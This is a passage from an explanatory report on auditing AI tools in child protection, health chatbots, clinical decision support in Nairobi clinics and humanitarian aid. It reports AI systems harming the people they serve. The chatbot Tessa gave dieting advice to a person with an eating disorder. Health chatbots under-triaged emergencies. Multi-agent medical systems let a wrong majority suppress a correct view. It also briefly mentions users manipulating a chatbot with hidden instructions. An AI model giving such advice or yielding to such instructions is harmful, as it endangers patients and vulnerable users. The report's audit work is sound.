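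The worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and sound more professional, but denied entering personal information. The commissioner's office concluded that the worker probably had entered it, because names appeared throughout the suspect passages and colleagues said they had seen the worker type in clients' names. Nobody could check directly because the department had no access to what staff typed into ChatGPT.

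The department then reviewed all 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled in a year and found signs of ChatGPT in 100. This count is uncertain because the reviewers looked for clues such as American spelling, unusually sophisticated language and overly positive descriptions, and sometimes disagreed about whether they were seeing ChatGPT or just poor work. They found no other case in which the text had distorted the risk to a child so badly. Nearly 900 staff across the department, about 13%, had visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. The department emailed them to ask what they used it for, and ten replied.

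The department had relied on general technology and privacy policies. The commissioner's office found these inadequate and ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar tools for child-protection staff until 5 November 2026. The department accepted that it had breached privacy rules but argued that the investigation had not found staff using generative AI for sensitive work. The commissioner's office rejected this argument because a court report about a child at risk is sensitive work.

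A block stops staff from using the listed sites on work devices, but they can still use their own phones, where the department would have no log of visits. It also doesn't reduce the paperwork that led the worker to ChatGPT. Approved tools could help with some of that paperwork and leave a record that auditors can inspect, but Ontario's experience suggests that staff won't switch just because an approved tool exists. Whichever tool they use, a manager who signs a report needs to know which passages a machine drafted and have enough time to compare them with the case file.

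## 2023 to 2026: Health chatbots and clinical advisers are tested with real users

Unlike an AI scribe's mistakes, which a clinician can correct before signing the note, a chatbot's mistakes go straight to the user. Between 2023 and 2026, researchers began testing medical chatbots with ordinary users as well as on exam questions, and the two kinds of test gave very different results. They also tested systems that advise clinicians, and one trial tracked whether patients recovered.

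### Tessa changes after launch

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, had offered a free chatbot called Tessa since February 2022, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Researchers had originally designed Tessa to help prevent eating disorders. In spring 2023 NEDA was closing its helpline and promoting the chatbot. Sharon Maxwell, who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, tried it.

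Maxwell first asked how Tessa supported people with eating disorders and got a harmless answer. She then asked whether she could lose weight safely without engaging her disorder. Upworthy Science's *Can AI chatbots help with eating disorders?* reports that Tessa said yes and recommended cutting 500 to 1,000 calories a day and losing one to two pounds a week. This advice is dangerous for someone with an eating disorder, though most people would find it unremarkable.

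NEDA took Tessa down. It told Cheddar News that its arrangement with the supplier, now called Cass, allowed "zero opportunity for generative programming". But Michigan Public (2023) reports that AI features added after the researchers designed Tessa produced the weight-loss advice. Cass reported unusual activity that suggested an attack by bots or malicious users. Such an attack would not explain the answer to Maxwell, who had asked an ordinary question.

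Testing before launch could not have caught the fault in Tessa, because the features that caused it were added later. Testers can read every reply if a chatbot only chooses among prewritten ones, but a generative model composes new replies, so the earlier tests no longer applied to the system people were using.

NEDA said it had seen nothing similar among 5,289 earlier users, according to the AI Incident Database. Even if staff had read every conversation, this would show only that the failure rate was probably below about 1 in 1,800 for the versions those people used. A charity can protect itself better by sending a fixed list of risky questions to the live chatbot every day, even if the supplier hasn't announced an update. Aid agencies that offer chatbots to displaced people depend on their suppliers in much the same way.

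### Why exam scores mislead

GPT-4, an OpenAI model, could answer 90% of US medical licensing questions correctly in 2023, according to VentureBeat. But an exam doesn't test whether a person at home can decide what to mention to a chatbot, because the question writer has already picked out the facts that matter and put them in medical language. It also doesn't test whether the person can understand the answer and act on it.

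Researchers at Oxford measured how much this matters in a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes it as the largest user study of its kind. Participants were given medical scenarios written by doctors. In one, a student develops a terrible headache on a night out and finds it painful to look down. He has bleeding around the brain and should go to hospital immediately, but the scenario also includes distracting details, such as his drinking and recent exams.

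Participants had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table combines figures from VentureBeat and The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*.

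| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using a model | At most 34.5% | 44.2% |
| People using their usual methods | 47.0% | No worse than with a model |

People with a chatbot named a relevant condition less often (34.5%) than people without one (47.0%). VentureBeat reports that those without a chatbot were 76% more likely to name one, but this seems to confuse odds with probabilities, since 47.0% is only about 36% higher than 34.5%.

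GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when it had the full scenario, but transcripts show that it did so in only 65.7% of its conversations with users. One reason is that users left out details. In a conversation with Command R+, someone with the symptoms of gallstones didn't say where the pain was, and the model wrongly suggested indigestion. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. AAP's *Not a real doctor* describes two participants who asked about a brain bleed. One was advised to seek help immediately and the other to rest in a quiet room.

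Accuracy fell by at least another 31 percentage points between GPT-4o's replies and the users' final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, and users had no good way to tell which were right. A more knowledgeable model would not necessarily fix this.

The participants were acting from a script, and someone who is really ill may describe symptoms better or worse. The researchers also used the models without the instructions that a company would add to a medical product, and didn't test reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The trial is therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of today's chatbots, but much stronger evidence that a model's score when tested alone doesn't predict how well people will do when they use it.

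### Simulated users are too helpful

Recruiting more than a thousand people is slow and expensive, so auditors often use a second language model to play the user. The Oxford researchers tried this too, telling a model to act as a patient, write in everyday language and use no medical knowledge. The simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the human participants did. An auditor relying on them would have greatly overestimated how well people do with these chatbots.

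*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) suggests why. It compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks, none of them medical. The simulators gave more information at the start than people did, objected less often when a conversation went wrong, and tended to rate the results more favourably.

*VeriSim* (2026) added communication problems to simulated patients and measured how often medical models still reached the right diagnosis. Accuracy fell from 79.2% to 63.1% for OpenBioLLM-70B, a large model, and from 64.2% to 41.8% for the much smaller BioMistral-7B. These figures don't show how the models would do with real patients, because the auditor decides how confused the simulated patients are.

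*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compared model-generated patients with people trained to play patients with respiratory problems. The models conveyed similar clinical facts but differed in conversational style and emotional expression. Simulated users are a cheap way to find failures and compare versions of a chatbot, but auditors still have to test real people to measure how often people get the wrong advice.

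### A chatbot that asks the questions

The Oxford researchers expected that a medical chatbot for the public would have to ask users for information instead of relying on them to know what matters. A Google trial supports this. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to one of five chatbots built on Google's Gemini models. They described their own symptoms to the chatbots.

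One chatbot let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before settling on a diagnosis, and their accuracy was on average about 28% higher. An answer counted as accurate if the chatbot's top five suggestions included the diagnosis the participant reported getting from a clinician. Chatbots that chose their own questions did about as well (72.1%) as those that used the standard questions doctors learn to ask (77.5%), and chance could explain the difference.

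Clinicians also read 517 of the conversations and wrote their own lists of likely diagnoses. Other clinicians judged these lists and the chatbot's without knowing which was which. When only one of the two lists contained the right diagnosis, it was the chatbot's about two and a half times as often as the clinician's. However, the clinicians who wrote the lists had to work from transcripts and could not ask questions themselves.

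Google tested its own system, so this was a first-party audit. Only 1,228 participants, about 9%, reported a diagnosis from a clinician, and nobody checked those reports against medical records. A second test on 1,509 people from a general survey panel gave a similar accuracy, 72.6%, so the result is less likely to be specific to Fitbit users. But the trial did not measure whether people understood the suggestions or went to the right place for care. It shows how to get better information from users, which solves about half of the problem the Oxford trial found.

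### ChatGPT Health and the 52% figure

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on January 7, 2026. Two days later a team led from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, began testing it on triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, reported that ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52% of emergencies. Their log lists the underlying model as a reasoning version of GPT-5 mini.

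The team wrote 30 cases, each with and without measurements such as blood results. They made 16 variations of each version by changing the patient's race, the patient's gender, whether there was an obstacle to getting care, and whether there was a remark that might sway the answer, for a total of 960 prompts. ChatGPT Health had to answer with one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency room now), and could not ask questions. Three doctors had classified the cases independently and then agreed on the right answers.

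The 52% comes from 64 responses about only two conditions, worsening asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). During peer review, the researchers added four textbook emergencies.

| Condition | Responses | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Worsening asthma | 32 | 28 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 32 | 5 |
| Stroke | 32 | 0 |
| Anaphylaxis (severe allergic reaction) | 32 | 0 |
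| Bacterial meningitis | 32 | 0 |
| Aortic dissection (tear in the main artery) | 32 | 0 |

The rate across all six conditions is 17%, but like the 52% figure, it depends on which conditions the researchers chose. One peer reviewer pointed out that the 16 variations hardly changed the answers, so the chatbot had not really faced 960 separate tests. The results suggest that ChatGPT Health recognised obvious emergencies but was bad at recognising one that was still developing, at least in the case of asthma.

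It also made the opposite mistake, recommending a doctor's visit in 65% of responses about patients who could safely stay at home. Without measurements, this rose to 95%. Race and gender made no significant difference. In borderline cases, 13.3% of answers moved away from the usual one when the swaying remark was included, compared with 3.3% without it.

According to Pulse, OpenAI objected that the study did not reflect typical use of the product and said that it continually updates the model. At launch, OpenAI had said that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). The disclaimer is a weak defence because people will describe emergencies to a health chatbot anyway. In their reply to the reviewers, Ramaswamy and colleagues also noted that OpenAI's own health benchmark covers emergency referrals.

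The objection about typical use is more serious. The researchers argued that the chatbot would probably do no better with real users, because the test cases were complete and well organised. But real users can answer a chatbot's questions, and the test did not allow it to ask any.

### The same cases in a different format

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the 60 basic cases to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but did not test ChatGPT Health itself. They kept the medical facts the same and varied the wording and the form of the answer. The table shows the results for the asthma and ketoacidosis cases on which the 52% figure is based.

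| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| As a patient might write | Free text | 50% |
| As a patient might write | One letter only | 21% |

Two language models converted the free-text answers into letters. Every answer counted as under-triage had been scored as "see a doctor within 24–48 hours", but many were more cautious than that. A typical reply about ketoacidosis told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not check. A clinician reviewed 23 of the free-text answers, and 20 seemed safe.

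Scoring may not explain all the failures. A model may give different advice when it has to choose a letter, and the researchers acknowledge that their design can't separate this effect from that of the scoring. In a smaller experiment with another asthma case, the effect was in the opposite direction. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but chose the right letter in only 4 of 25 attempts.

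The newer models changed one result. Given the original prompt and an asthma case that included measurements, they recommended the emergency room in all 12 responses, whereas ChatGPT Health had failed to do so in 13 of 16. They still under-triaged asthma in 8 of 12 responses when the case described only symptoms. The clinician who reviewed the answers doubted that this patient needed an emergency room, so part of the remaining disagreement is about what care was medically appropriate.

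Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend a test in which the model can ask questions and gets answers the auditors wrote in advance. This would be closer to real use than a single message and would avoid overly helpful simulated patients.

### Chatbots and people in mental distress

Psychiatric emergencies are harder to recognise because there is usually no blood test or oxygen reading to go by. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 chatbots on 112 invented cases, ranging from people who needed routine care to people who needed help immediately. For each case, the chatbots received one message, typically about 560 words, containing every relevant fact.

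The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), always by recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. Their explanations often described the person as deteriorating badly, but justified waiting because the person was not suicidal or violent. The chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 cases, so their confidence ratings would not have warned a user that the advice was wrong.

Of their errors, 97% exaggerated the urgency. Among people who needed an assessment within a week, only about 20% of the recommendations were right. Exaggerating the urgency is safer than understating it, but it can send people to crowded emergency departments unnecessarily. Some of these errors are debatable, since two clinicians who rated the same case agreed only 63% of the time.

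Newer chatbots were not consistently better at detecting emergencies. In four comparisons of an older and a newer model from the same family, the detection rate rose by 7.1 and 4.2 percentage points in two families, stayed the same in one and fell by 3.6 points in another. Each chatbot was tested on at most 28 emergencies, so a change of 3.6 points is one case. A much larger test would be needed to show whether detection had really improved or worsened.

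Ramaswamy and colleagues found a less predictable failure in ChatGPT Health, which can show a banner directing users to crisis support. In one test case, a person had suicidal thoughts and had identified a method. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also included laboratory results and vital signs. Across the three cases in which the person had identified a method, the banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses, compared with 23 of 32 for a person who had not identified one. An audit that tested only the first case, without laboratory results or vital signs, would have missed the failure.

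### What a single message cannot test

People in distress rarely put everything into one message. Weilnhammer and colleagues point out that someone with mania or paranoia may want to talk about a grand plan or a suspicion without seeing it as a symptom. An auditor can test how a chatbot handles this by having a simulated user reveal the facts gradually over a long conversation. The user might mention sleeping badly in the third message, a plan to spend their savings in the tenth, and a belief that their family is spying on them in the twentieth.

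Such a conversation can reveal failures that a test with one message and one reply cannot. The chatbot may never ask about the person's safety, or may fail to connect facts mentioned far apart. It may give good advice at first and drop it when the person objects. It may also start to agree with a false belief after many friendly exchanges. Even Tessa's failure took two questions to find, because its answer to Maxwell's first was harmless.

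Weilnhammer and colleagues recommend testing chatbots in conversations where they have to draw out the facts, but they did not run such tests. Their 5.5% rate therefore applies only to emergencies that someone has described in full, and the rate could be much higher for emergencies that become clear only gradually.

It would be unethical to assign suicidal people to an untested chatbot, so simulation is easier to justify here than in a trial about headaches. But the simulated person has to be realistic. *PSI-Bench* (2026) compares simulated patients with depression against human data, and its results agree closely with the judgement of mental health professionals. A simulator that passes this check could still be more talkative and cooperative than many people in a crisis, so a chatbot that does well with it might still fail with someone who withdraws or argues. If a chatbot fails even with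 a cooperative simulated person, it has a real problem.

### When medical agents agree on the wrong answer

Errors can also build up when language models exchange messages with each other. In a medical multi-agent system, several models are assigned the roles of specialists, such as a cardiologist and a radiologist, then discuss a case and produce a joint answer. Designers hope the models will catch each other's mistakes, as a team of doctors might.

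In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested six multi-agent medical AI systems. They read samples from 3,600 records of agents' discussions and identified ten failure modes. They then had another model check each step of 14,400 further discussions for those failures. The cases came from medical question sets, some with images, rather than from patients in care.

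In 5.11% of cases, an incorrect consensus suppressed a correct minority view. For example, one of four agents might correctly identify a rare infection while the other three agree on a common one. If the final summary follows the majority, a clinician will see a confident answer and won't know that one agent had identified the rare infection. Automation bias makes this apparent agreement especially hard to question.

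The discussions rarely worked as independent checks. In 98.42% of cases, agents repeated their first opinions instead of looking at the evidence again. In 28.76%, the final answer gave weight to an agent's assigned role at the expense of the evidence. The rate of this failure rose from 35.30% at the first attempt to combine the opinions to 68.75% at the third. Harder cases may need more rounds, which could explain part of the increase. Many of the systems were also less accurate than a single model working alone when that model was strong.

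The model that checked the discussions made mistakes too. Zhu and colleagues had medical experts review 200 failures it had flagged and 200 steps it had cleared. The experts rejected 48 of the flags and found 6 failures among the cleared steps. Figures such as 5.11% are therefore rough estimates, especially for rare failures.

An auditor needs the full record of the discussion to find this failure, because the final answer shows only that the system was wrong. Zhu and colleagues want clinicians to see the disagreements as well. A clinician might then notice the correct minority view, but would also have more to read.

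### Penda Health tests an adviser in its clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, provide much of the care. Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs in the background while the clinician fills in the patient's record. It shows a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a possible mistake seems, and the clinician decides what to do.

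In July 2025, Penda and OpenAI published a study of AI Consult, a tool powered by OpenAI's GPT-4o model, covering nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to Devex. Independent physicians judged the errors, iAfrica reports, but the organisations behind the tool ran the study. The study did not measure whether patients got better.

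Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then studied patient outcomes in a randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Between April and July 2025, they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They assigned clinicians rather than patients because what a clinician learned from the tool with one patient could affect how they treated the next. Experts then decided which patients' treatment had failed within 14 days.

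| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Patients who died or went into hospital | 14 | 17 |

Slightly more treatment failures occurred with AI Consult, but the two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and only 24 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show that the tool prevents treatment failures. The trial largely rules out a big benefit or a big increase in failures, but it was too small to rule out rare serious harm.

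The clinicians' work seemed to improve. Experts reviewed 2,000 records, and the odds of them rating a diagnosis or treatment plan as appropriate were about 70% higher with AI Consult. Some of this may reflect better record-keeping, because the tool prompts clinicians to complete the record, which the experts judged. The trial found no clear difference on specific tasks such as prescribing antibiotics correctly to patients with a fever or starting treatment for high blood pressure.

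The tool cost about four US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. Patients in both groups were equally satisfied. Better records at almost no cost may be reason enough for a clinic network to keep the tool, even without proof that patients recover more often.

### Why fewer errors may not mean better health

Many errors in primary care don't change what happens to the patient. About 60% of the patients in the trial had a fever or an infection, and many such illnesses get better whatever the clinician does. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, makes this point in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, and says that even a meaningful improvement in clinical reasoning may produce only small changes in outcomes that are very hard to measure.

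Suppose treatment fails for 200 of every 10,000 patients, and clinicians' errors cause a quarter of those failures. A tool that prevents 16% of the harmful errors would prevent 8 of the 200 failures. A trial would need about 470,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, even if it could assign patients individually. The Penda trial had fewer than 5,000 in each group.

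Experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of the tool's advice that came with red alerts and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's choice was unjustified in 72% of cases. Much of the tool's good advice therefore did not reach patients, just as much of the chatbots' knowledge had not reached their users in Oxford. Patients may also stop taking their medicine, and 14 days is too short to see the benefit of treating high blood pressure.

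Penda already audited its clinicians regularly, which left less room for improvement, so the same tool might do more in a clinic with weaker supervision. Clinicians often ignored the tool's advice, even though it was usually good. A newer model might give better advice, but this would help little if they still ignored it, so future trials could test different ways of presenting the alerts. Trials could also focus on patients for whom the right treatment quickly makes a large difference, such as young children with severe infections. There would be more failures to prevent among these patients, so a trial could detect a benefit with far fewer of them.

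## 2023 to 2026: Aid agencies adopt AI before anyone can audit it

In its trial, Penda Health could check within 14 days whether a patient's treatment had failed. An aid agency may never learn what happened to a family it turned away, because the family may have fled again. Agencies have still adopted AI quickly, partly because they are short of money. In *I’m a humanitarian leader who’s all in on AI. Here’s why*, Annan (2026) writes that aid has shrunk by 25% since 2024, while almost 260 million people need assistance. Annan leads research at the International Rescue Committee (IRC), which works in conflict zones and refugee camps.

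### What aid workers use AI for

Aid workers mostly use AI for office work. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026) describes a January 2026 survey of 1,729 people in more than 120 countries. Of these people, 95.3% had used AI for work and half used it every day, mainly for writing, research, summaries and translation. About two thirds of those using AI relied on commercial tools such as ChatGPT. Nearly 30% used AI agents, which take actions on a user's behalf.

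In the survey, 23.3% of respondents said their organisation had a formal AI policy. The share was 39% in UN agencies, 31% in international charities and 13% in local organisations, whose staff were the most likely to use AI daily. The survey was voluntary, and people interested in AI were probably more likely to answer it. This may inflate the figures for AI use, but it is less likely to explain why so few respondents reported a policy.

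Fewer than 10% of respondents used AI for forecasting, satellite imagery or other technical work, but these systems can affect far more people than a badly written email. In their foreword to *A Governance Framework for Humanitarians using AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), British government officials write that AI already influences targeting (choosing who gets aid), eligibility decisions and fraud detection. Geo News' *Humanitarians look to put the AI in aid* (2026) describes plans to detect mass displacement from mobile phone data and to send remote-controlled trucks into dangerous areas.

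The International Rescue Committee alone uses AI in 20 projects, according to its *How the IRC is using AI to reach more people in crisis*. One gives teachers an AI mentor on WhatsApp. Another is meant to use satellite images to find children whom no census has recorded, so that vaccination teams can reach them. Annan hopes it will find 10 to 20% more children and cut the cost per child by 25%, but the pilots had not started when Annan's article appeared in October 2026.

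Access Now's *Buyer beware*, based on more than 70 interviews, concludes that AI mostly enters aid work without agencies deciding to adopt it, as staff try out chatbots and technology companies add AI features to software that agencies already use. An agency can then run a system it has never tested, as the charity behind the chatbot Tessa did.

### People missing from the files, and people the files expose

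Aid agencies often work where registries are incomplete, and an ordinary accuracy test can't reveal that households are missing. Suppose that 3,000 households in a district need food aid, but only 2,000 of them are in the agency's registry, and a targeting model selects 1,800 of those 2,000. An auditor with the code, the model and the whole registry would calculate a detection rate of 90%, but the rate among all the households in need is 60%.

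Finding the missing households requires looking outside the registry, for instance by visiting a random sample of dwellings. Galdon Clavell and Magaard similarly argue that evaluators should estimate the missing population independently. Satellite images could help locate dwellings, but they can't show who lives there or what those people need.

Accurate data can also be dangerous in a war. A map of where people have fled helps an agency send food but would help an armed group find them too. *The governance gap in humanitarian AI*, by McElhinney, Mazumder and Tjalve, lists "dual-use data risk", of which this is one form, among the sector's main problems. Access Now warns that such tools could contribute to surveillance and unlawful attacks on civilians. Measuring precision or calibration would not reveal this danger, and improving the model could make it worse. An auditor has to check who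 can see the data, where the supplier stores it and who else the supplier works for.

People who receive aid can seldom challenge a decision. In their framework, McElhinney and colleagues write that suppliers rarely design a way for recipients to complain, and that a typical appeals process stops at the staff member who uses the software. The lack of complaints also deprives auditors of evidence. English patients found mistakes in their AI-written records because they could read them, but a family removed from a food list may not know that a computer scored it. The EU's AI Act won't help much, since its list of high-risk systems doesn't include an aid agency's own score for allocating cash.

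Agencies can consult people before launching a system, but only some consultations give those people any power over it. People who depend on an agency for food have good reason not to criticise its new chatbot. The framework's fieldwork in Kakuma, a refugee camp in Kenya, suggested that consultation fails because aid providers hold the power, rather than because refugees know too little about AI.

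### Forecasts that find crises but miss the turn for the worse

Agencies grade hunger on the five-phase IPC scale, where phase 3 is a crisis, phase 4 an emergency and phase 5 a famine. *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning* (2026) tested whether models could predict that an area would be in phase 3 or worse, be in phase 4 or worse, or deteriorate into a crisis. The models performed satisfactorily only when predicting phase 3 or worse. Emergencies and deteriorations were rare, making up less than 5% of cases in half of the test samples.

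"Satisfactorily" here included an F1 score above 0.5. The F1 score combines precision and the detection rate by dividing twice their product by their sum, so it is high only if both are high. But a score of 0.5 is easy to exceed when crises are common. In one of the study's two classification systems, typically about half of the cases were crises, so predicting a crisis in every case would give a precision of about 50%, a detection rate of 100% and an F1 score of about 0.67.

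Using an area's previous phase raised the F1 score by up to 20 percentage points, though by no more than 7 in the full data set. Some of a forecast's apparent skill may therefore come from predicting that existing crises will continue. Aid workers usually know about those already and most need warning of new crises, which the models predicted badly. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite FEWS NET, a famine early-warning network that has run since 1985, as showing that a hunger forecast helps only if food and money can move in response.

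### A score that fell from 0.679 to 0.014

The most detailed published test of an aid organisation's AI before and after launch is of a news classifier built for Insecurity Insight, which gathers reports of violence affecting aid, education, health care, food supplies and the protection of civilians, and passes the information to aid agencies. Its old software handled only English. *Operationalizing AI for Good* (Abilov, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Dataminr built a replacement that also reads French and Arabic and recognises a new category, food security.

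Seven experts at Insecurity Insight labelled articles for the developers. The new model then ran alongside the old one for two weeks, much like a silent trial in a hospital. At a threshold that caught 85% of the relevant English articles, staff would have had to read 951 articles a week instead of 46, which was more than they could manage. The partners chose a much higher threshold, at which about 90% of flagged articles were relevant. This cut the weekly total to 367, but the share of relevant articles the model caught fell to about 40%.

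After launch, the model flagged 496 articles a week in the three languages, which was apparently still more than staff could review. The published counts imply that they reviewed only 171, including 142 of the 326 English articles and 17 of the 129 Arabic ones, so most of the new Arabic coverage probably went unread. The system was useful even so, because staff confirmed 154 relevant articles a week, compared with 43 before.

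Four months after launch, the developers compared the model's category labels with the reviewers'. The table gives the F1 scores for English articles.

| Category | Test before launch | Live system |
|---|---|---|
| Food security | 0.679 | 0.014 |
| Aid security | 0.729 | 0.672 |
| Education | 0.773 | 0.669 |
| Health | 0.681 | 0.758 |
| Protection | 0.708 | 0.908 |

A score of 0.014 means that for every article that both the model and the reviewers assigned to food security, there were about 140 that only the model or only the reviewers assigned to it. The reviewers had marked no French or Arabic articles as being about food security.

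The reviewers' labels may have been at fault. When the developers read articles to which the model had given high food-security scores, they found that reviewers had failed to apply the label because their instructions were unclear. Missing labels can sharply lower a model's measured score. Suppose 100 articles are about food security, and the model flags 80 articles, 60 of them correctly. Its F1 score is 0.67. If the reviewers label only 2 of the 100 articles, and the model has flagged one of those two, its measured F1 score falls to 0.02.

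Abilov and colleagues also suggest that there may have been few food-security events in those months, or the news may have changed since training. Nobody can say how good the model was. The service was disappointing in any case, because the developers had expected eight times as many food-security articles but the number rose only from one to three a week.

An auditor who saw only the 0.014 might have told the developers to retrain the model on the new labels, which would have taught it to ignore news about hunger. Auditors therefore need to check a sample of the labels before they trust a score. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite an audit of speech recognition in India in which poor labels also distorted the results.

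The classifier's precision at finding relevant articles also dropped in the last month of data, in all three languages. Dataminr gave Insecurity Insight instructions for monitoring and retraining the model, but an organisation with hardly any engineers may struggle to follow them. Dataminr deserves credit for publishing a poor result for its own product, which few developers in this field have done.

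### Signpost fails one answer in four

Signpost, the IRC's information service, has reached 20 million people, and its moderators have advised nearly 591,000 of them individually. Many of the moderators are themselves displaced. The IRC wanted an AI assistant to draft answers, and tested one for six months in Greece, Italy, El Salvador and Kenya before any client could use it. Moderators and protection officers, who work to keep people safe from violence and exploitation, judged whether its answers were safe, centred on the client and sensitive to trauma. The share of answers that passed rose from 52% to 77%.

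The IRC decided that 77% was not good enough to let the assistant answer people on its own. A human checked every response, and the most sensitive questions never went to the model. This was a first-party audit, and Annan was writing to persuade other agencies to adopt AI. But unlike Ontario's tests of AI scribes, the audit led to a real restriction on the product.

An answer with a cold tone lowers the pass rate as much as one that directs someone to a closed shelter. An agency that uses such a test should count dangerous answers separately, because a rise from 52% to 77% could come entirely from improvements in tone.

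The arrangement also depends on the moderators catching the assistant's errors. Staff reported working about 70% faster, which leaves less time to check. If 230 of every 1,000 drafts fail, people receive 23 bad answers when moderators correct nine out of ten of the failures, and 115 when they correct half. The IRC could measure the share that moderators correct by planting errors in the drafts, as with AI scribes, provided it fixed any they missed before the answers went out.

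### Testing answers in the languages people speak

A chatbot that passes tests in English can still fail in the language a refugee uses. In *SAFE AI Tools and Guidance*, McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) explain that developers train most commercial models mainly on English and a few other widely used languages, and that suppliers' test results may not show how much worse the models perform in others. They warn of subtle mistranslations and dropped negations. If a chatbot drops the "not" from "do not cross at the northern checkpoint", the sentence still reads fluently, and someone who follows it could be killed.

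Auditors can look for this by putting the same questions to a chatbot in each language and asking fluent speakers to judge the answers. Suppose the chatbot answers 180 of 200 questions acceptably in English and 120 of 200 in Somali. The overall pass rate is 75%, but the Somali rate is 60% and the English rate is 90%, a disparity ratio of 0.67. A single pass rate for a service in several countries, such as Signpost's 77%, could hide a difference this large.

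Auditors who use software to translate the answers back into English risk missing mistakes, because the translation may hide them. The questions also need to come from people who live in the place. A translated English question may be grammatical without resembling anything a refugee would ask, and it won't include local names for offices and documents.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that tests of this kind are scarce or missing for most African languages and for many regional varieties of Spanish, Portuguese and Asian languages. Each small agency that wants one has to write its own. It would be much cheaper for funders to pay for a shared set of questions that every agency in a country could use.

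### Thirteen assessments that their authors don't call audits

Galdon Clavell and Magaard found no fully published second- or third-party audit of a deployed system in Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. The closest work they know of is their own, a set of thirteen assessments that Eticas carried out in Africa, Asia and the Pacific between 2022 and 2026 with FAIR Forward, an initiative of the German development agency GIZ. Most of the assessed systems serve long-term development rather than emergency relief, but they have similarly limited data and small teams.

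The thirteen systems included a landslide warning system in Rwanda, a model that estimates coffee harvests from photographs in Uganda, and a chatbot that gives farming advice in Kenya and India. Each assessment began with a survey and a scoping call. The assessors then studied the system's documents, held detailed sessions with developers and local experts, and wrote a report on its risks and possible remedies. They looked at bias, privacy, reliability, governance and security.

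Every assessment found something to fix. For the coffee model, the assessors recommended balancing the numbers of men and women better in the training data and removing farmers' identities before publishing the records. Rwanda's warning system relied on historical records that did not represent the whole area, so the assessors suggested adding data on population and construction. The team behind the farming chatbot had tested its answers carefully, but had no organised defence against users who manipulate a chatbot with hidden instructions, and no plan for AI incidents. It was also unclear who would be responsible if a farmer followed bad advice, because several organisations supplied the data, the model and the service.

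Eticas doesn't call these assessments audits because they were "light-touch" and followed a method adapted to GIZ's programmes instead of Eticas's full audit procedure. Most also took place early in development, when there was little or no field use to examine. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report no error rates for any of the thirteen systems. The assessments could show that a training set contained too few women, for example, but not how far off the harvest estimates were for women's farms.

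Early assessments have an advantage because changing a training set costs much less than changing a system that thousands of people already use. The teams also handed over their code, data and models. But a team that followed all the advice got no certificate, contract or extra funding for it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard see this as the main weakness of the arrangement, and they are probably right, since small teams with deadlines tend to put off work that nobody checks or rewards.

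### How the SAFE AI framework works

In May 2026 the aid sector got its own rulebook, the Standards and Assurance Framework for Ethical AI (SAFE AI). CDAC Network, an alliance concerned with trustworthy information in crises, developed it with the Alan Turing Institute and the consultancy Humanitarian AI Advisory, and the British government paid for it. It is voluntary and builds on NIST's risk framework.

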